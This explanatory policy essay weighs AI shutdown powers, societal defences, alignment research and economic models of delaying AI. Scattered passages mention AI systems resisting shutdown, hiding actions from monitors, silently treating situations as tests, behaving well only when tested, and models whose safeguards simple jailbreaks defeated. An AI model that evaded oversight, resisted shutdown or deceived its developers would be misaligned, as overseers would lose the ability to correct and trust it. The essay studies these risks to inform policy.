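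A fixed limit on computing power also becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in two years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly lower the limit as efficiency improves. But a lower limit covers more companies and computers, so the system would become more intrusive over time.

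#### Should sceptics want one too?

Barnett and Scher argue that even people who see no need to stop AI development now should agree that humanity should be able to stop it. Whether to use that ability to delay AI is a separate question. The monitoring it requires could also help governments prevent terrorism and other threats to national security.

Having the switch carries some risk, though, because officials might use it wrongly. For someone who puts the chance of the dangerous world at 5%, carrying on and testing first are both worth 90 on average under the running example's original payoffs. Even a small chance of a mistaken halt then makes having the switch worse than not having it. If catastrophe counts as −1,000, carrying on is worth only 45, and the switch is worth having as long as the chance of a mistaken halt in the favourable world is below about 47%.

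A mistaken halt is reversible in principle, but the switch could also help someone establish a lasting tyranny. If that also counted as −1,000, the switch in this example would be worth having only if the chance of tyranny were below about 4%. Sceptics therefore have good reason to want an off switch only if they think catastrophe would be far worse than a missed opportunity and trust the safeguards against abuse. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful and lasting political order under their plan as medium, and the risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low.

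*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends a less drastic way to keep options open. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but hire experts, secure access to information and prepare flexible legal powers. Winter and Bullock argue that these preparations take years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start too late. They also warn that regulations are hard to change once in place. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made largely obsolete.

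They would spend almost unlimited public money on such preparation. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless and a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would be worth many times its cost. That reasoning works for measures whose only drawback is the money spent, but less well for a power to shut down AI, which a future government could misuse.

### Who controls the switch?

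Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits. They add that a few companies would control the market, and that only those companies' staff would have the access needed for much safety research.

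They also think such policies make society more fragile. If thousands of products use the same model, one flaw affects all of them, much as worms spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping AI in a few hands may also neglect other defences, leaving it badly exposed if someone steals a model or a rival country builds its own.

This objection is strongest against rules that let officials choose who may continue. A halt that applies to everyone above the same computing limit leaves less room for favouritism and does not give any company a monopoly. But if officials can shut down large computing clusters remotely, a hacker or a government that seizes the controls might be able to as well, and the shutdown could disrupt every hospital and power company that relied on those clusters.

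The argument that enforcement is impossible depends on how much hardware AI development needs. Barnett and Scher note that frontier training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes it fairly easy to detect, but that this could change. An off switch based on computing power may therefore work for only a limited time. It also wouldn't stop people from running existing open-weight models, which takes much less hardware than training them did.

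### Expiry dates, appeals and shared authority

In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which shows how the law could limit a narrower shutdown power. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, cut off users and shut the systems down completely. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after certain incidents, including when an AI system resists a shutdown, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or unintentionally kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

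The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Under the bill, the secretary would also consider milder measures when setting the rules, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. Companies would have to preserve a system's parameters when they shut it down, so they could restart it if the order was a mistake.

Researchers had found a way to misuse Fable, but the secretary probably could not have used this power against it because no qualifying incident had occurred. Requiring an incident protects companies from orders based on speculation, but it also makes the power available too late if the first serious incident is irreversible.

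A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This is better than no clear route of appeal, but a court can test the government's reasons only if it sees the evidence. Where publishing the details would help attackers, judges could examine them in private while the government published a summary.

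The bill sets no expiry date for an order. Adding one would make officials justify a longer shutdown instead of leaving the company to argue for its end. The right length for an order depends on how long an investigation takes. In June, Anthropic needed less than three weeks to examine the bypass and build a new filter, so a 30-day order would have been long enough. Automatic expiry could be dangerous if the problem remained and a divided legislature failed to renew the order, so it might be better for a court or an independent agency to decide on extensions.

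The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and report to Congress, but would not need anyone's consent. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set proper standards and a process for such decisions. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly proposed that governments be able to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism.

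Requiring two bodies to agree on a shutdown would reduce abuse but make it harder to stop a real danger. Suppose each body orders a shutdown in 80% of the cases that need one and 10% of those that don't, and that they judge independently. If both must agree, they order a shutdown in 64% of the cases that need one and 1% of those that don't. If either can act alone, those figures rise to 96% and 19%. A sensible compromise is to let either body order a short shutdown and require both to extend it. This works only if the second body examines the evidence itself, since two bodies that rely on the same mistaken report will make the same mistake.

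## Do defences and alignment research help in either future?

Officials can shut down a dangerous AI system only after someone recognises the danger. Repaired software and spare vaccine factories protect people even if nobody does, and they also protect against open-weight models, which nobody can recall. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their policy advice on such measures. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, over decades and with people still in control.

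They accept that they may be wrong about this, so they want policymakers to prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them fail. They also want policies that people with very different values can accept, which favours funding defences over restricting what people may build.

The resulting programme aims to build resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm from any source and recover. This work has to happen before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't require predicting exactly what will. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups.

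| Measures | Examples | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | No regret |
| Groundwork for defence and policy | Research on risks, technical expertise in government, international cooperation | No regret |
| Specific safeguards | Early-warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to use AI | No regret |
| Spreading access and authority | Competition, open-weight releases, several regulators instead of one | Helpful if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control |

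Narayanan and Kapoor call these measures no-regret without estimating their costs. An early-warning system that is worth 3 in either world but costs 5 would help however AI turns out, but would still waste money. They also count incentives for defenders to adopt AI as no-regret, yet put "ensuring AI is widely available for defense" among the measures that could backfire. A government might have trouble doing one without the other.

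### What two opposing camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three authors of *AI 2027*, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, who expect far faster change. The statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, followed a two-day workshop at which several of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed to find any. Both camps want to:

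- fund alignment research, because nobody has solved the problem, while treating every AI system as possibly misaligned
- keep current AI systems from controlling critical systems on their own, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions
- require transparency and independent audits, and build up expertise in government
- let AI spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible
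- watch for a company that is making very rapid progress in secret by automating its own research.

They still disagree about what comes later. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, only faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They think such a system could develop only through long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace. The *AI 2027* authors expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI does all the research. The statement takes no position on open-weight releases or on slowing AI development.

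The two camps start from opposite forecasts, so their shared recommendations don't depend on either forecast being right. But they are only two camps, and the list would be too weak for people who want to halt AI development now and too strong for people who want no new rules. The agreement also covers only the next few years.

The two camps can also be wrong about something they agree on. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of 2026. Their policies don't depend on this prediction, but the mismatch suggests that "the next few years" may be shorter than they thought.

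### Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

Fixing a software flaw protects equally well against criminals, foreign governments and misaligned AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated searches for flaws favour defenders, and Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 supports their view. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

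This head start ended in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks on its own. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past those of Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also point out that defenders can use GLM-5.3.

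In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months for two other open-weight models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can therefore expect roughly half a year, and perhaps less in future, before open-weight models match the cyber capabilities of the best closed ones.

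Suppose a restricted model finds 10,000 flaws and defenders can repair 1,500 a month. With a six-month lead over attackers, defenders would leave 1,000 flaws for them to use, but with a four-month lead they would leave 4,000. Money spent on faster repairs may therefore do as much good as money spent on finding more flaws.

A security repair protects users only after they install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work out a flaw from the published repair and exploit it during the "patch gap", the time between the repair's publication and its arrival on users' computers. Publishing a repair can therefore help attackers if users have to wait for it.

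One response is to install repairs as soon as they appear, but hurried repairs can break things. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies had outages within about a week in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. They add that rushing to repair flaws found by AI can cause new glitches. The US government saw no sign that the outages were linked or malicious, so they are not good evidence that AI has made computer systems less reliable overall.

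Installing a repair before testing it can still be rational. Suppose an untested repair has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $1 million, and two weeks of testing would reduce that chance to 0.1%. Testing saves $9,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $10 million, testing is worth the delay only if the chance of a break-in during those two weeks is below 0.09%. AI that helps attackers raises that chance, so more organisations will be better off accepting the occasional outage. They can limit the damage by installing a repair on a few machines first and keeping a way to undo it.

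People disagree about how well defenders are coping. So many critical flaws came to light in October 2026 that some called it "Black October", and the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stands by this but is less comfortable with the word "fine", since he now expects an expensive change in how the industry works with software. He notes that finding a flaw is only one of several steps an attacker must take to do harm. His evidence covers only the first months after GLM-5.3's release, and attackers may take longer to make full use of a new tool.

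### Preparing for pandemics

The case for pandemic preparedness doesn't depend on AI, because pandemics also occur naturally. Disease monitoring, clean indoor air and the capacity to make vaccines quickly would help against natural outbreaks and many pathogens that someone might create with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the long-standing argument that governments invest far too little in preventing pandemics.

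Even a modest effect can justify a large programme. Suppose, in round numbers, that a severe pandemic costs the world $10 trillion and happens once in 50 years on average. The expected loss is $200 billion a year, so a programme costing $20 billion a year pays for itself if it prevents a tenth of that loss. If AI made such pandemics twice as common, preventing a twentieth would be enough. But if they happened only once in 500 years, the programme would have to prevent all of the damage to break even. The case for preparing therefore depends much more on how common severe pandemics are, which we can partly estimate from historical records, than on forecasts about AI.

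Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is widely available online. They would rely on defences that work wherever terrorists get their information, such as restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment. This underestimates AI if a model can do more than repeat what is online, for instance by helping a beginner correct mistakes in the laboratory. But controlling materials would then matter even more, because developers can't rely on open-weight models to refuse to help. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

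Clean air and disease monitoring are more robust than some other kinds of preparation. A stockpile of vaccine against one strain of flu may be useless against another virus, and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them could cause the outbreak they are meant to prevent.

### The two sides of alignment research

Better software security and clean air limit the harm a dangerous AI system can do, while alignment research aims to keep the system from trying to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is useful but put more trust in audits, monitoring and other means of control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, accepts that control can work while AI is close to human ability and can buy time for better solutions, but argues that it will fail against much more capable systems. Good passwords and spam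 filters stop ordinary criminals, but they won't stop a determined national intelligence service. Intelligence services don't rely on computer security alone; they also check that their staff aren't working for the enemy.

If that is right, alignment research could decide the outcome in the dangerous world. It is also useful in the favourable one, because a business that lets an AI system pay its bills needs the system to pay them correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that alignment has reduced harmful and biased outputs and has been "instrumental" in the commercial use of language models. Companies therefore have their own reasons to fund the work that customers notice, so public and charitable money probably achieves more when spent on other alignment work, such as detecting systems that behave well only during tests.

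Alignment research that makes models easier to sell also brings in money for building more capable ones, so it may make the danger arrive sooner. It may also give the wrong people more power. For example, an official planning to seize power would find an obedient system more useful than an unreliable one.

Alignment research can also give companies false confidence. Suppose it cuts the chance that a system is misaligned from 20% to 10%. The company responds by giving the system more freedom, which raises the chance that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe from 30% to 70%. The overall risk then rises from 6% to 7%. Both camps in the joint statement would avoid this by refusing to rely on alignment alone, however well the research seems to be going.

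In the running example, suppose alignment research costs 2 in either world, and more reliable products are worth 3 in the favourable one. In the dangerous world, the research has a probability f of preventing the catastrophe, which turns −100 into +100. In the favourable world, it has a probability h of causing a catastrophe through haste or misplaced trust. The research is worth 1 − 200h in the favourable world and 200f − 2 in the dangerous one. At even odds, the average is 100(f − h) − 0.5, so the research is worth doing if f exceeds h by more than half a percentage point. It is a no-regret measure only if f is above 1% and h is below 0.5%. Someone who thinks alignment research has a 10% chance of preventing catastrophe and a 2% chance of causing one should support it, although it isn't a no-regret measure because h is too high.

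#### What researchers can do now

The value of f depends on whether researchers can make progress in time. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, gives some indication. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed for a complete account of how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but researchers are making headway in translating a model's internal activity into readable text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

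*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make such translations. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The second copy can do this well only if the description contains much of the original information. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee a true explanation, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

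This work is becoming more urgent because developers can learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already monitors deployed models with tools that read their internal activity, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. The team also investigates incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

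These tools are useful in either world, since developers also need to know why a harmless product misbehaves. But they are better at finding particular faults than at ruling faults out, which is where false confidence would be most dangerous. The emphasis on quick results makes sense if transformative AI arrives within a few years. If it takes decades, companies may regret having put less effort into a fuller understanding, which universities and governments could continue to fund.

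### Using AI without becoming dependent on it

Both camps in the joint statement think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. People benefit from the products, learn what AI does well and badly, and can use it to defend themselves. But dependence on AI grows with use, so promoting its spread can make society both better defended and less able to withdraw a dangerous system.

The seriousness of this conflict depends partly on how quickly people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careful institutions to take decades to adopt it where mistakes have serious consequences, which would leave time to keep other methods working. AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. Doctors who ask a chatbot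 for a second opinion can easily stop, but a hospital that never decided to adopt AI may not know how much it relies on it.

Keeping a backup is often cheap compared with doing without one. Suppose a hospital would lose $10 million if it suddenly had to stop using an AI system, but only $1 million if its staff had practised another method. If the practice costs $100,000 a year, it is worth paying for if the chance of having to stop is above about 1.1% a year. Even then, many hospitals would probably skip the practice, because patients and other hospitals bear part of the harm from a failure. Regulators could require regular practice in critical services, much as they require fire drills.

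Rules can also limit the damage a technology does without stopping people from using it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American regulators let automated trading continue but introduced new limits such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend spending on things that become more valuable as AI spreads, such as worker training, open government data and a reliable electricity grid. These make AI more useful without tying anyone to a particular model, and a reliable grid is valuable even if AI proves less useful than expected.

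The conflict is hardest to avoid when the defence itself relies on AI. During the June 2026 suspension, the partners who used Mythos 5 to protect software lost access to it for at least two weeks. Defenders can prepare by arranging access to a second company's model, but an order covering both companies would cut off both models. An open-weight model on the defenders' own computers would keep working, but attackers could download it too.

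## Is slowing AI down a robust action or a bet?

Slowing AI down could give us more time to repair software, prepare for pandemics and solve alignment. But if AI turns out well, a slowdown gives up far more than these measures do, because everyone waits longer for the benefits. Researchers who have modelled the trade-off reach different answers, mainly because they disagree about how people learn and what they lose by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) favours gradual adoption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) argues that faster adoption is often better. Bostrom suggests reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly.

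| Model | What makes AI safer over time | Main cost of waiting | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Years pass and people learn whether AI is harmful | Lost output | Slow adoption, least dangerous uses first |
| Gans | People use AI and see what goes wrong | Lost output and lost knowledge | Fast adoption if people can undo it, often partial adoption if they can't |
| Bostrom | Researchers reduce the risk | People die before the benefits arrive | Rapid development, then a short pause |

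### If people learn just by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after finding that the models harm learning.

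In a simple version of their model, a sector should adopt the new technology when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss, which is the product of the chance that the technology is harmful (μ), the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if so (λ), the chance that the sector couldn't switch back (η), and the size of the loss (in square brackets). The size of the loss is the old output the sector would give up for good, plus the damage beyond what the new technology produces. The damage is δ times the new technology's output, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

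Faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more capable technology also does more damage. In a sector where the yearly damage would be three times the output, the net loss is twice the output. If the technology grows by 2.6% a year and people discount the future at 4%, the loss from being stuck with it forever is 2/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 143 times the sector's annual output. If it grows by 3.8%, the loss is 1,000 times annual output, while waiting another year gives up only that year's gain.

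Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average, half the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of harm, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. With these numbers, the formula gives the following adoption paths.

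| Years from now | Share of sectors using a technology that grows 2.6% a year | Share using one that grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| Full adoption | after about 40 years | after almost 60 years |

The faster technology is slightly ahead at first because it offers a larger gain. Later, the fear of being stuck with it matters more.

Companies would adopt the technology sooner than this, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use by sector or, where that is impractical, banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

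The size of their result depends on a growth rate very close to the discount rate, which makes distant damage enormous. The model also breaks down if growth exceeds the discount rate, so it can't represent the tenfold acceleration of growth that forecasters associate with transformative AI. It also covers only the use of AI, but a company could lose control of a system in its own laboratory while schools and banks were still deciding whether to adopt it. Slow adoption helps against misuse and dependence on AI, but does little to prevent loss of control during development.

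### If people learn only by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that people discover harm only by using AI, so wider use makes them more likely to notice a problem.

Suppose AI yields +100 in each of two equally weighted periods if it is harmless and −100 if it is harmful. If people can't learn which it is, they should use it only if the chance of harm is below 50%. But if full use in the first period reveals the answer and people can then stop, they should use it whenever the chance of harm is below 67%. At 60%, they expect to lose 20 in the first period, but the 40% chance of gaining another 100 in the second is worth 40 on average, so they should try AI even though they think it is more likely to be harmful than harmless.

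If people can't undo their adoption of AI, the best course at even odds is to begin with half the economy, which is worth 12.5 on average. Adopting AI everywhere at once is worth 0, but would be worth 50 if adoption were reversible. So making AI easier to withdraw is valuable in itself and is also a reason to use AI sooner.

Gans therefore favours policies that help people limit harm once it appears. If regulators choose to delay, they should make sure the learning they are waiting for actually happens.

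His examples are harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and learn from. The argument doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to use the lesson in the second period.

The two economic models agree more than their main conclusions suggest. When people can learn about a harm only by using AI, they can start with small trials in sectors where mistakes do little damage and can be reversed. Acemoglu and Lensman would also start in those sectors. When researchers can study a danger before the system is used, for instance by testing whether it deceives its developers, they can use a delay to learn more about it.

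### If delay costs lives

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. His simplest model compares launching it now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

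(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%.

The result depends almost entirely on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The simplest model also leaves out the option of waiting for a safer launch, which would be far better for someone facing a 90% risk.

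Bostrom's next model includes that option. Each year, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage and 2.5% of people die of other causes. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%. That improvement of one fortieth roughly equals the share of people who die in the meantime, so there is little reason to wait. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, an improvement of a tenth, so waiting is clearly worthwhile.

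The table gives a selection of the delays that maximise life expectancy in Bostrom's model.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
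| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

Bostrom then adds three complications one at a time. People may care less about the distant future, life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer, and people may be unwilling to risk the life they have for a much longer one. The next table shows how the best delay changes when safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year.

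| Version of the model | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after launch twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, people dislike gambles | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the last version, the risk of extinction at the best launch date is still between 18% and 21%. People in this model accept that risk because they have so many years to gain.

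The basic model probably overstates the harm of waiting. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to about 0.8% of humanity a year, less than a third of the rate he assumes. He gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over 40 years, although most people alive today are young and will die much later. At 0.8%, the best delay with a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress rises from eight months to about 11 years. The right delay is somewhat shorter, because people's risk of death rises as they age.

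#### Fast first, slow later

Bostrom also varies the rate of progress to reflect his view that safety research will go fastest just after AGI arrives. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. After that it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year and 10% for five more years.

The first 1.3 years after AGI arrives would therefore cut the risk by nearly half, more than the five years before it would. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. At 20% it is less than four months, and at 80% it is three years. If developers with a 20% risk could also choose how soon to reach AGI, the best plan in the model would be to skip the five years before AGI and then pause for 1.3 years once it arrives. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

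Research on ageing that doesn't need superintelligence could justify a longer pause. If such research had already given people very long lives by the time AGI arrived, the best pause at a 50% initial risk would be 6.1 years instead of 1.3, because fewer people would die while waiting.

The plan works only if the pause begins before AI systems become dangerous. If a system could escape its developers' control while it was still automating research, a pause that began only once the company had AGI might come too late.

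### Whose lives count, and who decides

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out every future generation, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped make their interests central to the study of extinction. He adds that the calculation ignores what living people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of extinction in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

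Readers of the paper raised similar objections, and one argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, as one voice in what he calls a "moral parliament", and doesn't claim that only the interests of living people matter. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. People want their children to outlive them, which favours delay, but they also want their parents to live, which favours speed.

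Even a little concern for future generations makes the delay much longer. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. These people would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

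If only humanity's survival mattered, the reason not to delay AI would be the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime, rather than the deaths of individuals during the delay. Scott Alexander's guesses about bioweapons, nuclear weapons and social decline during a 30-year pause amount to a risk of about 0.5% a year. With an initial AI risk of 20%, the best delay is then about 14 years if safety research reduces the AI risk by 10% a year, and about five years if it reduces it by 50% a year. So people who agree about whose lives count can still disagree about how long to pause if they expect safety research to progress at different rates.

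Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When a reader objected that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that anyone can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He also doubts that the real decision will come from a fully legitimate process.

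This reply defends the analysis, but it doesn't justify acting on it without people's consent. A surgeon who correctly calculates that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission. A long pause also imposes a delay on people who haven't agreed to it, particularly those who are seriously ill and would accept the risk of going ahead. But failing to rescue someone usually needs less justification than exposing them to a new danger, so requiring consent favours delay overall.

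### How different delays hold up

Nobody knows the initial risk or how fast safety research would reduce it, so a robust delay has to do acceptably well across a range of guesses about both. The table below uses Bostrom's basic formula and his 2.5% death rate to compare three choices in four possible futures. It assumes that developers could launch superintelligence today, that everyone stops during the delay and that the delay ends on time. The figures are life expectancies in years for people now alive.

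| Future | Launch now | Wait 2 years | Wait 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk, falling 10% a year | 1,330 | 1,280 | 987 |
| 50% risk, not falling | 700 | 668 | 505 |
| 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 700 | 794 | 886 |
| 50% risk, falling 50% a year | 700 | 1,167 | 998 |

The two-year wait reduces life expectancy by less than 5% if it turns out to be a mistake, and it is much better than launching now if safety research is fast. Its largest regret is 91 years, compared with 343 for the 14-year wait and 467 for launching now. A short pause is therefore much like insurance. The 14-year wait is a bet that the risk is high and that research reduces it steadily. If either assumption is wrong, people lose about a quarter of their life expectancy.

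These figures include only living people and probably overstate what we lose by waiting. Someone who cares about future generations could reasonably prefer the longer delay in most of these futures. But if research makes no progress, safety is not a reason to delay.

#### If rivals continue

A developer that pauses alone may let a less careful rival launch first. Suppose a one-year pause would cut the risk from the developer's own system from 20% to 10%, but a rival whose system carries a 30% risk might launch first. The pause reduces the overall risk only if the chance of the rival launching first is below 50%.

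Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead. Many of the pauses in his model last longer than that, and those longer pauses would require an agreement. One option he mentions is for the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

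Even an agreement to slow AI can make matters worse. If it exempts national security, research may move to the military, with less public oversight. If it stops AI training but not progress in chips and algorithms, capabilities may jump when the agreement ends, and society will have had less practice living with weaker systems. A country that suspects others of cheating may restart in secret.

#### If the pause doesn't end

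If a pause became permanent, people now alive would have only the 40 years they can expect today. If the risk from launching now is 50% and falls by 10% a year, a two-year pause is better than launching now only if the chance of its becoming permanent is below one in eight. If the risk falls by 50% a year, that limit rises to about 41%. Faster safety research therefore makes a pause more valuable and justifies accepting a higher chance that it never ends.

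### A fixed date or a moving limit

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a plan to delay superintelligence by about 14 years, to 2040. On Bostrom's basic model, a delay that long suits someone who puts the initial risk near 80% and expects research to reduce it by about 10% a year. It also suits someone who puts the initial risk at 20% and cares mainly about humanity's survival. It is far too long for someone who puts the initial risk at 5% and counts only people alive now.

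In November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something more flexible. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and passing one would require showing that the safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

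A fixed date is easier to check, but it ignores how quickly research succeeds. If alignment turned out to be easy, people would wait for years without benefit, and if it were still unsolved in 2040, the date alone would protect no one. A limit tied to safeguards can adapt to either case, but someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and companies in a hurry benefit from a generous judgement. Bostrom similarly thinks that rules tied to safety standards may be better in theory than an outright ban but hard to write precisely.

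Companies also need a way to tell when a model has reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. For example, a model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. That training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company could respect the limit and still build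 a more dangerous system.

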